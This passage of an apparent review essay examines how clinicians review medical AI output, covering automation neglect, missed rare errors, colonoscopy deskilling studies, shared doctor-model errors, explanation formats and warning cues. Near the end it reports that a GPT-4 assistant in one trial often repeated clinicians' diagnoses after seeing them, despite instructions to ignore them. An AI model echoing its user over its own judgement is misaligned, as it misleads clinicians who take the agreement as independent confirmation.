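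The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its predictions, they moved their own assessments towards them, but their average accuracy did not improve. Confident predictions that a disease was absent improved accuracy, while uncertain predictions reduced it.

To explain this, the researchers estimated how much weight radiologists gave to each source:

log(final odds) = *b* × (evidence from the AI) + *d* × log(radiologist's own odds)

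For someone who combined the two correctly, *b* and *d* would both equal 1. The estimates were 0.26 for *b* and 0.88 for *d*. AI evidence that would multiply the odds of disease by ten if taken at face value therefore multiplied them by only about 1.8. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect, the reverse of automation bias.

Distrust of the AI does not seem to be the main cause, since only 16% of the radiologists thought it was inaccurate. In the fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and colleagues likewise attributed people's underuse of AI more to overconfidence in their own judgement than to a low opinion of the AI.

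The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray they had read. Suppose that 10% of patients have a disease, a radiologist who sees a shadow puts the probability at 50%, and the AI puts it at 30%. If the AI usually gives about 60% for X-rays that he puts at 50%, its 30% is a reason to lower his estimate. But if he treats the 30% as independent evidence, he raises his estimate, because 30% is well above 10%. A radiologist can therefore move his estimate in the wrong direction even when he gives the AI too little weight.

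*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows in theory that a reviewer who allows for the overlap between their own information and the AI's always adds something, however good the AI becomes. As the AI improves, a reviewer who ignores the overlap eventually makes its decisions worse. If the two have almost the same information, this happens as soon as the AI becomes more capable than the reviewer.

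The radiologists could see the clinical history, which the AI lacked, and this brought their assessments about 4% closer to the specialists' judgement. The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of its predictions and their readings would have been more accurate than 86% of them, so even perfect review would have brought a real but modest gain.

### Letting the AI decide some cases alone

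One response is to remove the reviewer from cases where the AI makes very few mistakes. *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload* found that software could identify half of the normal chest X-rays while remaining very sensitive to urgent findings. Normal images made up 29% of the total, so radiologists could have skipped about 15% of all the X-rays. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (2026) reports that disease appears in 1% to 20% of preventive chest X-rays. Reading so many normal images may make radiologists more likely to miss the abnormal ones.

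The break-even condition supports this policy unless missing a disease does far more harm than ordering a needless scan. A hospital also needs to know the AI's error rate on the X-rays the AI would clear, not just its average across all X-rays, and would have to keep checking a sample of the cleared ones.

Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, oppose automating the easy cases. They argue that doing so would leave clinicians with only the hardest ones and lead to complacency and a rapid loss of expertise. This is a serious objection for trainees, who learn what normal looks like by seeing many normal images, but they did not test it in an experiment. Their other main claim, that population statistics cannot give certainty about an individual, is weaker. A doctor's judgement does not give certainty either, so a hospital still has to compare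 how often the AI and the doctor are wrong.

### Giving each case to one party

Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to divide cases between radiologists and AI in their experiment. The best plan sent most cases either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI. That is because the radiologists made mistakes when combining the AI's prediction with their own judgment. If they had combined the two correctly, the best plan would have sent many more cases to radiologists with AI, so better training could change the result.

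Another possibility is to divide a case into separate tasks. Software might measure a nodule, for example, while the doctor decides whether this patient should have a biopsy. The evidence for such arrangements is thin. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments before mid-2023 that assigned tasks in advance, and the average gain could be due to chance. In their 2026 update, studies that divided the work had better results, but they may also have differed from the other studies in other ways.

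A third option uses both the doctor and the AI on every case without letting either overrule the other. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, researchers combined diagnoses that physicians and language models had made separately, and the combined diagnoses were more accurate than those from physicians only or models only. This keeps a doctor from dismissing a correct suggestion, but it saves no time, because the doctor still diagnoses every case. Another limitation is that the models worked from finished written summaries of the cases.

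### Keeping a person for other reasons

Some decisions need a person even if the AI is more accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues note that in such cases it makes sense to compare the person using AI with the person working alone. By that standard, AI assistance usually helps.

An AI recommendation that fits the written case can still be wrong for the patient if the case leaves out something the doctor knows. For example, the doctor may know that the patient lives alone and has no way to get to a clinic tomorrow. If the AI recommends an outpatient test and the doctor admits the patient instead, an experiment based on the written case would count this as a false override, although the doctor made the better decision. The false override rates in such experiments may therefore overstate the harm that doctors would do in practice.

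Getting a patient's consent is different, because it doesn't require the doctor to repeat the diagnosis. A patient with chest pain may refuse to go to hospital, and someone has to explain the risk and respect the patient's decision. A doctor can do that without changing the AI's estimate of the risk.

Responsibility is harder to separate from the power to overrule the AI. A hospital could make a named doctor answerable for choosing and monitoring the system without asking for a signature on every X-ray. But if it asks for a signature, the doctor must be able to refuse, and some refusals will be mistakes. The radiology experiment suggests that a refusal deserves more confidence when it is based on something in the patient's history that the AI did not have. A doctor who only reads the same X-ray differently may well be less accurate than the software.

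## Does review get worse as models improve?

As models improve, reviewers probably catch a smaller share of the errors. People find rare targets harder to spot, and they put less effort into checking a tool that is usually right. They may also lose some of their own skill, and the errors a good model still makes may be ones its reviewers would make too. Patients can still be safer, because a better model makes fewer errors. Much of the evidence comes from tasks that only resemble the review of AI output, such as reading mammograms or sorting job applications, so the size of the decline in clinics is unknown.

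### A better model with a worse reviewer

Suppose a hospital replaces an AI that is wrong in 10% of cases with one that is wrong in 1%, and the share of errors its doctors miss rises from 30% to 60%. The table shows the results for 10,000 outputs.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors | 1,000 | 100 |
| Share that the doctors miss | 30% | 60% |
| Errors that the doctors catch | 700 | 40 |
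| Errors that reach patients | 300 (3%) | 60 (0.6%) |
| Outputs read for each error caught | about 14 | 250 |

Doctors now miss twice the share of the AI's errors, but only a fifth as many errors get through because the AI's error rate has fallen tenfold. In general, fewer errors reach patients whenever the AI's error rate falls by a larger factor than the miss rate rises. If the new model were wrong in 5% of cases, the two changes would cancel out and 300 errors would still get through. At 1%, no decline in review could undo the gain, because even doctors who approved everything unread would let through only 100.

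The table leaves out correct answers that the doctors change to wrong ones. By the break-even condition, reviewing the new model would add more errors than it removes if the doctors did this to more than about 0.4% of its correct outputs.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched for a target. They missed 7% of targets when the target appeared 50% of the time, 16% when it appeared 10% of the time and 30% when it appeared 1% of the time. Several groups, including Rich and colleagues, have replicated this low prevalence effect. If reviewers missed an AI's errors at the same rates, the share of all outputs that reached patients with an error would fall from 1.6% to 0.3% as the AI's error rate fell from 10% to 1%.

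Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested whether experts at work miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they slipped 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal workload of 14 breast radiologists, slowly enough that only about 1% of the mammograms in the clinic showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the 50 added cancers. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a single session and missed 12% of the cancers. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, all six radiologists found seven, and at least one radiologist found each of the other eight.

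The two settings differed in more than how common cancer was. Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where they believed the patients were real, and that this would have reduced the difference in missed cancers between the settings. Interruptions and time pressure in the clinic would have increased it. The researchers could not have run the ideal experiment, in which only the cancer rate varied, because radiologists would notice at once if half the women in a screening clinic had cancer.

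People who rarely see a target seem to demand stronger evidence before they report one, and they stop searching sooner, so they tend to raise fewer false alarms. In Evans's study, the radiologists recalled 20% of the healthy women in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, though that difference could be due to chance.

This caution could partly make up for the extra misses. If an AI is wrong 1% of the time, raising the miss rate from 30% to 60% adds 0.3 percentage points to the final error rate, while lowering the false override rate from 1% to 0.5% removes about 0.5 points. But patients are still worse off if the extra misses are cancers and the avoided overrides would only have led to unnecessary scans.

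Less expert reviewers may react differently. In *Hip fracture or not?*, when fractures were rare, experts became more cautious about reporting them on X-rays, while doctors from other fields, such as paediatricians and neurologists, became more likely to report one. A non-specialist checking a very accurate AI might therefore overrule it too often, although the study did not test that.

All these studies measured how people find rare targets or rare disease. Applying their findings to rare AI errors requires an inference, but a small one when a radiologist rereads scans that software has cleared, because the errors are scans that show disease. Suppose 500 of 10,000 patients have a disease, and the software clears every healthy patient. If it also clears 50 of the sick ones by mistake, the radiologist is looking for one diseased scan in about 190. If a better version clears only five of them,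 she is looking for one in about 1,900. CIOMS's warning about rare errors in drug safety relies on the same inference. The inference is weaker for text, because someone approving a drafted note may not be searching for anything in particular.

### A good record lowers effort

Reviewers may also check less because checking seldom finds anything. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua modeled this idea formally, with people having less reason to make an effort as the AI improves. He then hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés and gave some of the recruiters an algorithm's recommendations. Collins's *Human-AI collaboration* reports that recruiters with a better AI spent less time on each résumé, followed the recommendations blindly and did worse than those with a poorer AI. Those with the poorer AI stayed more critical and improved with practice.

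In the hospital example, the better model still left patients safer, but a modest improvement in an AI can lead to more wrong final decisions if reviewers become less likely to catch its errors. Suppose one AI is wrong 25% of the time and reviewers miss 40% of its errors, so that 10% of final decisions are wrong. Another AI is wrong only 15% of the time, but reviewers trust it and miss 80% of its errors, so that 12% of final decisions are wrong. If the AI instead made a tenth as many errors as before, final decisions could get worse only if reviewers had previously missed fewer than a tenth of its errors.

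It is uncertain whether clinicians would relax as much as the recruiters did. A doctor who approves a fatal dose may face a lawsuit, which is a strong reason to keep checking. But doctors also have other patients waiting, and a check that finds one error in 250 outputs is an obvious place to save time.

The effort clinicians put into review may also depend more on a tool's reputation than on its current performance. In the heart-sound experiment, physicians had heard that the AI was accurate, and few remarked on it when its performance declined. An update that made a model worse could therefore do unusual damage if clinicians had come to trust the model over several years.

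Scult, Havlik and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health*, apply the argument about effort to clinicians. They write that as AI becomes more accurate, the reviewer's work changes from clinical judgement to passive watching, and that even motivated people struggle to stay alert to rare events for more than 30 minutes. They base this on older vigilance research and did not measure it among their own clinicians. Some of the researchers work for Grow Therapy, a company whose AI coach has held more than 350,000 conversations without a clinician approving every reply, so they have an interest in the conclusion.

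The older research also doesn't fully match clinician review. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that participants in those experiments watched for brief signals, whereas a medical image stays on the screen until the reader moves on. A clinician can likewise reread a transcript. But this difference doesn't protect reviewers from missing rare problems, since Evans's radiologists could take as long as they liked over each image and still missed more cancers when cancer was rare.

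### Unaided skill and the Polish colonoscopy study

Doctors have to be able to do a task without AI to notice what the AI has missed. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied whether doctors keep that ability in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025). Four Polish centres introduced software that marks polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. The software switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so doctors still did many examinations without it. The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before the software was introduced with those from the three months after.

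The study measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination stayed the same, which suggests the doctors mainly missed less dangerous growths.

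With the software switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, also below the 28.4% from before they had the software. The difference could be due to chance, but it is more relevant to review than the main result is. If the software was pointing out adenomas that doctors would once have missed, and the detection rate still did not rise, doctors were probably overlooking others.

The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that doctors with fuller schedules may have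 had less time or been more tired.

Differences in patients' age and sex do not explain the fall, since adjusting for them hardly changed it. But the fall was much larger among the five female endoscopists (15.1 percentage points) than among the 14 men (2.9). Detection also fell most at the two centres that had started with the highest rates, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that those centres may simply have returned to normal after an unusually good period.

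Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. The analysis included 734 examinations with AI, or about 39 for each of the 19 doctors, all of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. A change of habit is more plausible, because a doctor used to seeing a box around each polyp may search less actively even when working without AI.

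van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a published letter about the study, call the change "skill reallocation". When a tool takes over part of a task, they argue, clinicians practise that part less and attend to others, much as people do with calculators and autopilot. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the tool is absent or misleading. But the Polish study did not show that the doctors had become better at anything else, so the reallocation is no better established than the loss. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses and that trials should now test whether the effect is real.

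A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
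|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors were no better or worse after the AI was removed than before. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times what they had been (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). That range excludes a fall as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69, though the two studies used different measures. The experienced Norwegians had also done far more examinations with AI, about 180 each.

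The Norwegian evidence is weaker for the less experienced group, because three of its seven doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies after the AI was removed. These doctors were also still learning, so two years of practice could have hidden a loss of skill.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so any harm may fade once doctors stop using it. That explanation would fit a change of habit, but it fits less well with a three-year study of 53 endoscopists described in *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Colonoscopies with and without AI took place over the same period in that study. In examinations without AI, the doctors with high detection rates continued to improve and the others showed no significant change. Here too, though, growing experience could have offset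 any harm from AI.

Learning with AI may even help beginners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had trained with AI later performed colonoscopies with better quality measures, but the study included only six doctors and used existing records. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a recent review, fairly describes the evidence on deskilling as inconsistent.

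None of this work compared a better AI with a worse one. Doctors plausibly lose more skill when they use a more accurate tool, because they have less need to search for themselves, but so far this is only an inference.

### Errors that doctors and models share

Even a fully attentive doctor whose skills haven't declined will miss an AI's error if she would have made the same one herself. Such errors can make up a larger share of the model's mistakes as it improves.

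*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) gives an invented example of 1,000 cases, shown in the first column of figures below. The doctor and the model are both wrong in 15 cases, compared with about seven if their errors were unrelated. The second column extends the example to a better model, which makes 50 fewer of the errors the doctor would have avoided but still makes all 15 shared errors.

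| Cases out of 1,000 | Original model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Only the doctor would be wrong | 80 | 80 |
| Only the model is wrong | 60 | 10 |
| Both are wrong | 15 | 15 |
| All the model's errors | 75 | 25 |
| Share of the model's errors that the doctor would also make | 20% | 60% |

Suppose a doctor catches every model error except those she would have made herself. The older model makes 75 errors and she misses 15 of them, or 20%. The better model makes only 25 errors, but she still misses 15, so her miss rate rises to 60% although she is exactly as good as before. A rising miss rate therefore doesn't prove that reviewers have become careless. Patients gain nothing from the better model in this example, because it avoids only errors that the doctor would have caught. They would have benefited if it had also avoided some of the errors she would have made herself.

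Two experiments described earlier measured how often clinicians make the same mistakes as the software. Without seeing the software's output, doctors in Madrid made about 40% of the copilot's mistakes themselves, and NHS readers missed 29% of the cancers that the mammography software had missed. Each experiment tested only one version of its tool, so they do not show whether this overlap grows as the tools improve.

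There are reasons to expect AI and clinicians to make at least some of the same errors. Amoei and colleagues cite a study in which mammograms that were difficult for radiologists were also difficult for AI. Language models may pick up doctors' habits of thought from medical texts. Even programs written separately can share failures. In a 1986 experiment, researchers ran 27 such versions of one program through a million tests each, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have by chance.

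Doctors and models also fail in different ways. Doctors make more mistakes when they are tired, while a language model may invent a reference or change its answer when someone reorders the same facts. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* examined 2,133 written cases and found that physicians' errors differed from models' errors more than different models' errors differed from each other. A second language model in the doctor's place would therefore probably share more of the first model's errors.

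The overlap can also grow when the doctor and the model work together. Amoei and colleagues describe an analysis of 58 cases from the trial *From Tool to Teammate*. When the model answered after the clinician, its answer included all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when it answered first. A doctor might mistake this agreement for independent confirmation.

Amoei and colleagues call it "complementarity drift" when a model improves on average but becomes less useful as a check on its users. They propose that hospitals look for it by comparing doctors' unaided answers with the model's on the same cases. To their knowledge, nobody has published such a comparison made on a hospital's own cases before the hospital adopted a language model.

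It would also take a very large sample. Suppose a hospital requires evidence that shared errors are no more than 1.2 times as common as they would be by chance. At the error rates in the example, a doctor and model whose errors were unrelated would pass that test in 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000.

### When patients could end up worse off

In the hospital example, the new model cut the errors reaching patients from 3% of outputs to 0.6%. Three changes could reverse that fivefold reduction.

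The hospital might use the new model much more. If it produces 60,000 outputs instead of 10,000, 360 errors reach patients, compared with 300 before. Whether this is worse depends on what happened before in the other 50,000 cases. If doctors handled them alone and were wrong 3% of the time, they made 1,500 errors, so the total has fallen from 1,800 to 360. If the model now does something nobody did before, such as sending unrequested advice to healthy people, the hospital has to weigh the extra errors against whatever good the new use does.

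The hospital might also remove another check because the new model seems reliable. Suppose a pharmacist used to review the doctors' decisions and caught 90% of the errors they missed. With the old model, 30 errors in 10,000 outputs got past both of them. If the hospital drops the pharmacist's check when it buys the new model, 60 get through. In this example, dropping the check increases the number of errors if it was catching more than 80% of those that reached it.

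Removing a check can also be safe, as the MASAI screening trial suggests, but that evidence came from a very large trial. A hospital that removes a check after a year without apparent problems with a new model has much weaker evidence.

The third possibility is that the remaining errors do more harm. If 5% of the old model's 300 errors are serious and half of the new model's 60 are, the number of serious errors reaching patients rises from 15 to 30. This could plausibly happen if a better model eliminates simple mistakes first and leaves errors in unusual, complicated cases, which may also involve the sickest patients.

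There is little direct evidence for such a shift, and the nearest warning comes from colonoscopy. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the three-year study of 53 endoscopists, points out that doctors found larger adenomas more often without AI than with it, and found invasive cancer at more than twice the rate. The letter suggests that the software distracts doctors by drawing their attention to trivial growths.

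That interpretation is uncertain because the study did not assign patients at random. The researchers matched the two groups on known characteristics, but the groups could still have differed in others. Invasive cancers are often large, so it is hard to believe that the software made doctors overlook half of them. It seems at least as likely that the two groups had different rates of cancer. The figures also concern where doctors look, so they do not show that newer software makes graver mistakes than older software.

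### Why planted errors can't settle the question

Trials with planted errors can show that reviewers miss mistakes, but not whether review gets worse as models improve, because the researchers set the error rate. That rate was 30% in Dratsch's mammography experiment and 50% in the Lahore trial, and it would have been the same whether the best available model was poor or excellent.

Researchers plant so many errors to keep their studies small enough to run. To estimate a miss rate of about 60% to within ten percentage points, a study needs to show reviewers roughly 90 errors in total. Reviewers would have to read about 300 outputs if 30% were wrong, but about 9,000 if 1% were wrong, and more if each reviewer contributed many of the readings. Few hospitals could spare doctors for long enough to read 9,000 outputs.

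Such frequent errors may also make reviewers more alert, so a miss rate measured at a 30% error rate could be lower than it would be at 1%.

The heart-sound experiment did test physicians with an AI whose accuracy varied. But the AI made only one mistake in the first ten sounds, too few to measure a miss rate, and after that its accuracy only fell. The experiment shows how physicians respond when a tool they trust becomes less accurate within about an hour. They might respond differently to a tool that improves over several years.

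Comparing the older and newer experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled also doesn't show whether review gets worse as models improve, because the tasks and participants changed along with the models.

A more direct test would keep the errors the same and vary the number of correct outputs around them. Researchers could mix 50 real AI errors with 100 correct outputs for one group of reviewers and with 5,000 for another, spreading the larger set over several months of ordinary work, as Evans did. If the second group missed more of the 50 errors, it would be because errors were rarer or reviewers made less effort. Measuring the effect of shared errors would require a separate study comparing the real mistakes of successive models with doctors' unaided answers to the same cases.

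## Which changes to the review process have been shown to help?

The best-tested remedy is a warning that flags doubtful AI advice. In a randomised trial with planted errors, doctors who had this warning scored 7.6 percentage points higher than doctors who did not. Explanations, general warnings and asking clinicians to answer before they see the AI's advice have produced mixed results, and some explanations made wrong advice more convincing. Second readers and test cases hidden in ordinary work may achieve more, but support for them comes mainly from indirect evidence and arithmetic.

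### A traffic light on each recommendation

After finding that planted errors in ChatGPT's advice misled doctors, the Lahore group tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). They gave 72 physicians six written cases and advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which the physicians could consult or ignore. The researchers planted clinically significant errors in the advice for three of the cases. According to a registry entry for the trial, every participant had to have at least ten hours of training in using language models.

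One group of physicians saw only ChatGPT's advice, while the other also saw two cues. The first cue was ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests, meant to give physicians a realistic idea of how often it is right. The second was specific to the case and consisted of a numerical accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light. Three language models from different families each rated the advice, and the light showed their average rating.

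According to the trial's abstract, the group with the cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be substantial or barely noticeable. If the cues helped only where the advice was flawed, the gain on those three cases was about 15 points. They may also have helped on the other three, because a green light encourages a hesitant doctor to accept good advice. The abstract doesn't report the two kinds of case separately, and the trial cannot show which of the two cues produced the benefit. The paper is also a preprint.

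The December 2025 protocol by Qazi and colleagues lists the raters as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, which also gave the advice. This probably did little harm in the trial, because the researchers had inserted the errors and there was no particular reason for GPT-5.1 to rate them highly. In a hospital the errors would be the model's own, and a model that has misdiagnosed a case may well misjudge it again when rating the diagnosis.

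The other two raters help only if they don't make the same mistake. Suppose all three models would attribute the vomiting of the child with diabetic ketoacidosis to a stomach virus. Each would rate the advice as accurate, the average would be high, and the light would turn green, giving a doctor who had some doubts a reason to drop them.

Let *s* be the share of wrong recommendations that get a green light. Suppose doctors miss 40% of errors when there is no light, 20% of those with a red light and 70% of those with a green one. Leaving amber aside, their miss rate with the light is

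*m* = 20% × (1 − *s*) + 70% × *s*

If 10% of the errors get a green light, the miss rate falls from 40% to 25%. If 40% do, the light makes no difference, and above that it raises the miss rate. Nobody knows what this proportion, *s*, is for errors that models make naturally. It could rise as models improve, if the remaining errors are ones that most models share. A physician's opinion would be a better safeguard, because physicians tend to make different mistakes from models, but it would cost far more.

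The light takes little extra compute, only three more model queries per recommendation. The trial covered six cases per physician, too few to show whether doctors would start to ignore the light after a few months, as many do with drug alerts.

### When explanations expose errors and when they hide them

A reviewer who can see the reasons for a recommendation might notice that one of them is false. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on diagnoses of skin conditions. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. Some participants saw only the AI's diagnosis and its confidence. Others also saw a heat map, a set of similar images or a written explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can interpret images.

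In one experiment, 623 people without medical training judged whether moles were melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Each saw 12 images, and the AI was right about ten of them. The table shows the change in their accuracy, in percentage points, once they had the AI's help.

| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
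| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Formats that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong. The written explanation had the highest average accuracy only because the AI was right five times out of six. Assuming each format helped and hurt by the same amounts, the written explanation would do worse than the bare diagnosis if the AI were right less than about 58% of the time. A developer who looked only at average accuracy would choose the written explanation, even though it made the AI's errors hardest to catch.

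The explanations rarely contained invented details. In one case the AI mistook a harmless but irregular mole for melanoma, and the explanation was that the mole's two halves did not match. Asymmetry is a recognised warning sign of melanoma, but harmless irregular moles can have it too. Someone who checked the claim against the picture would have found it true and trusted the wrong diagnosis more.

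In the other experiment, 153 primary care doctors named the condition shown in each image. Wrong advice hardly changed their accuracy, but without help they named the right condition first for only 11.5% of images. The AI was wrong on two or three of each doctor's 12 images, so if those were as hard as the rest, the average doctor had about 0.3 correct answers to lose. A doctor who would have been wrong anyway loses no accuracy by adopting the AI's mistake, so the figures don't establish Zewe's claim in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, the MIT announcement of the study, that the clinicians caught the AI's errors. A comparison with 320 medical students is better evidence that experience protects against such errors, because the students relied more on the AI for the same task.

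Written explanations raised the doctors' accuracy by 17.7 points, and the diagnosis alone raised it by 25.8. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) notes that this difference was not statistically significant. But with explanations, the doctors' confidence correlated more strongly with their accuracy (0.49, against 0.08 without AI). That could help review indirectly, since a doctor who knows she is unsure can ask a colleague.

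Radiologists were more accurate when AI advice included step-by-step reasoning in a study by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. In the study, 101 US radiologists reviewed 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others had GPT-4's advice in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis. The group with step-by-step reasoning was 12.2 points more accurate than the group without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points more accurate than the group given a single diagnosis with little or no explanation.

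Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with a list of diagnoses. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists gave its answer about 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 25% to 31% of the time with a diagnosis alone, while they gave its first answer 63% to 80% of the time with the list.

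Much of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning over a bare diagnosis may have come from more accurate advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave a bare diagnosis. In the cases where all three formats were right or all were wrong, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. It did have a significant advantage in a separate analysis that adjusted for whether the advice was correct, so the question remains open. The formats also failed on different cases, which could also have affected the comparison because some wrong answers are more tempting than others.

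The poor result for the list is surprising, because doctors routinely consider several diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of others. In the German experiment on reporting illegal posts, by contrast, people rejected wrong advice more often when they saw AI-generated arguments for and against several laws. The radiologists' list gave reasons for each diagnosis but no explicit reasons against any, which may explain the difference.

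An explanation can expose an error if it makes a specific claim that the reviewer can check against other information. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, describe a case in which GPT-4 stated that a patient had a fever. The clinician checked the case description and objected. The recorded temperature was 99.6°F (37.6°C), below the threshold for fever. The claim about the mole was just as specific, but it was true and fitted both diagnoses. To notice that it fitted both, a reviewer has to know which features distinguish one disease from the other. This may be why explanations often fail in practice, as they did for the hospital doctors in Jabbour's study.

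Explanations also take time to read. The step-by-step answers averaged 189 words, three times as many as the bare ones.

### Answering before or after the AI

If seeing advice early anchors a doctor's thinking, making the doctor answer first should help. Everett and colleagues tested this with 70 US clinicians, who had an hour to work through up to six cases. The cases came from the 2024 trial in which GPT-4 alone had outscored doctors using it. One group saw the AI's diagnoses before giving their own. The other group answered first, then pasted their answers into the system and could revise them. Both groups used a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to compare the clinician's opinion with its own and criticise each diagnosis.

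Clinicians who saw the AI first scored 85%, and those who saw it second scored 82%. The difference could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). The group that saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that most affect a patient.

This result doesn't show that seeing the AI's answer first is safer. The researchers planted no errors, and GPT-4 alone scored about 90%, so clinicians usually did better by following it. A workflow that makes clinicians defer more to the AI will look good whenever the AI is better than they are.

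Xu and colleagues also varied the order, using an AI that did make mistakes. The order made no clear difference to final accuracy in either experiment. They still conclude that seeing the AI's output first led to worse outcomes when it was wrong, and recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis beforehand. Their main evidence is that more people were "deferential" when they saw the output first, meaning that they were right only on images where the AI was right. Among doctors who received written explanations, the deferential share was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's output came first.

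That measure is a weak test of deference for these doctors. A doctor who is right about 11.5% of images has roughly a 74% chance of getting two or three given images all wrong without any influence from the AI, and would then count as deferential. The eight combinations of order and format had only about 19 doctors each, so 19 percentage points represents three or four doctors.

Two experiments that tested the idea more directly provide little support for having people record their own answer before they see the AI's advice. In Milan, radiologists who recorded their own reading first followed the AI's wrong advice almost as often as those who did not. In the heart-sound experiment, participants who answered first were less accurate in the last block, when all the advice was wrong.

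Answering first also uses up much of the time the AI was supposed to save, since the clinician has to work through every case. In Everett's trial it added about a minute per case, though chance could explain the difference. Even if it changes no one's mind, answering first gives the hospital a record of what its clinicians would have decided alone. The hospital needs that record to measure deference, loss of skill and the errors that clinicians share with the software. It could collect these answers for only a random sample of cases.

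The AI should also give its answer before it sees the clinician's. In Everett's trial, the AI often repeated the clinician's diagnoses when it had seen them, even though the researchers had told it to ignore them.

### Telling people that the AI may err

A warning about AI error is easy to add, and Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, found that it can help. Participants, who were not clinicians, looked at pictures of tissue made up of dark and light cells and decided whether the patient had a fictitious disease, using a simple rule about which colour was more common. An AI advised them on 60 pictures, repeatedly making the same kind of mistake, and they then classified 25 more without it.

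In one experiment with 175 university students, researchers told some that the AI was wrong 20% of the time and others that it was right 80% of the time. Although the two statements are equivalent, students who heard about the errors followed fewer wrong suggestions. In a second experiment with 198 people, a general warning about AI errors and bias made participants less likely to pick up the AI's bias. Without the warning, the bias persisted after the AI stopped giving advice.

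The third experiment added a group that worked without AI advice. The warning reduced the harm from the flawed AI tool, but people who received both the advice and the warning still made more errors than this group.

The task also made the warning more likely to help. The rule was simple and the cells were visible, so anyone who looked carefully could see that a suggestion was wrong. A doctor who is suspicious of a suggestion about an unfamiliar X-ray may still not know the answer. Jain's team also warned its fact-checkers, but some forms of wrong advice still lowered their accuracy.

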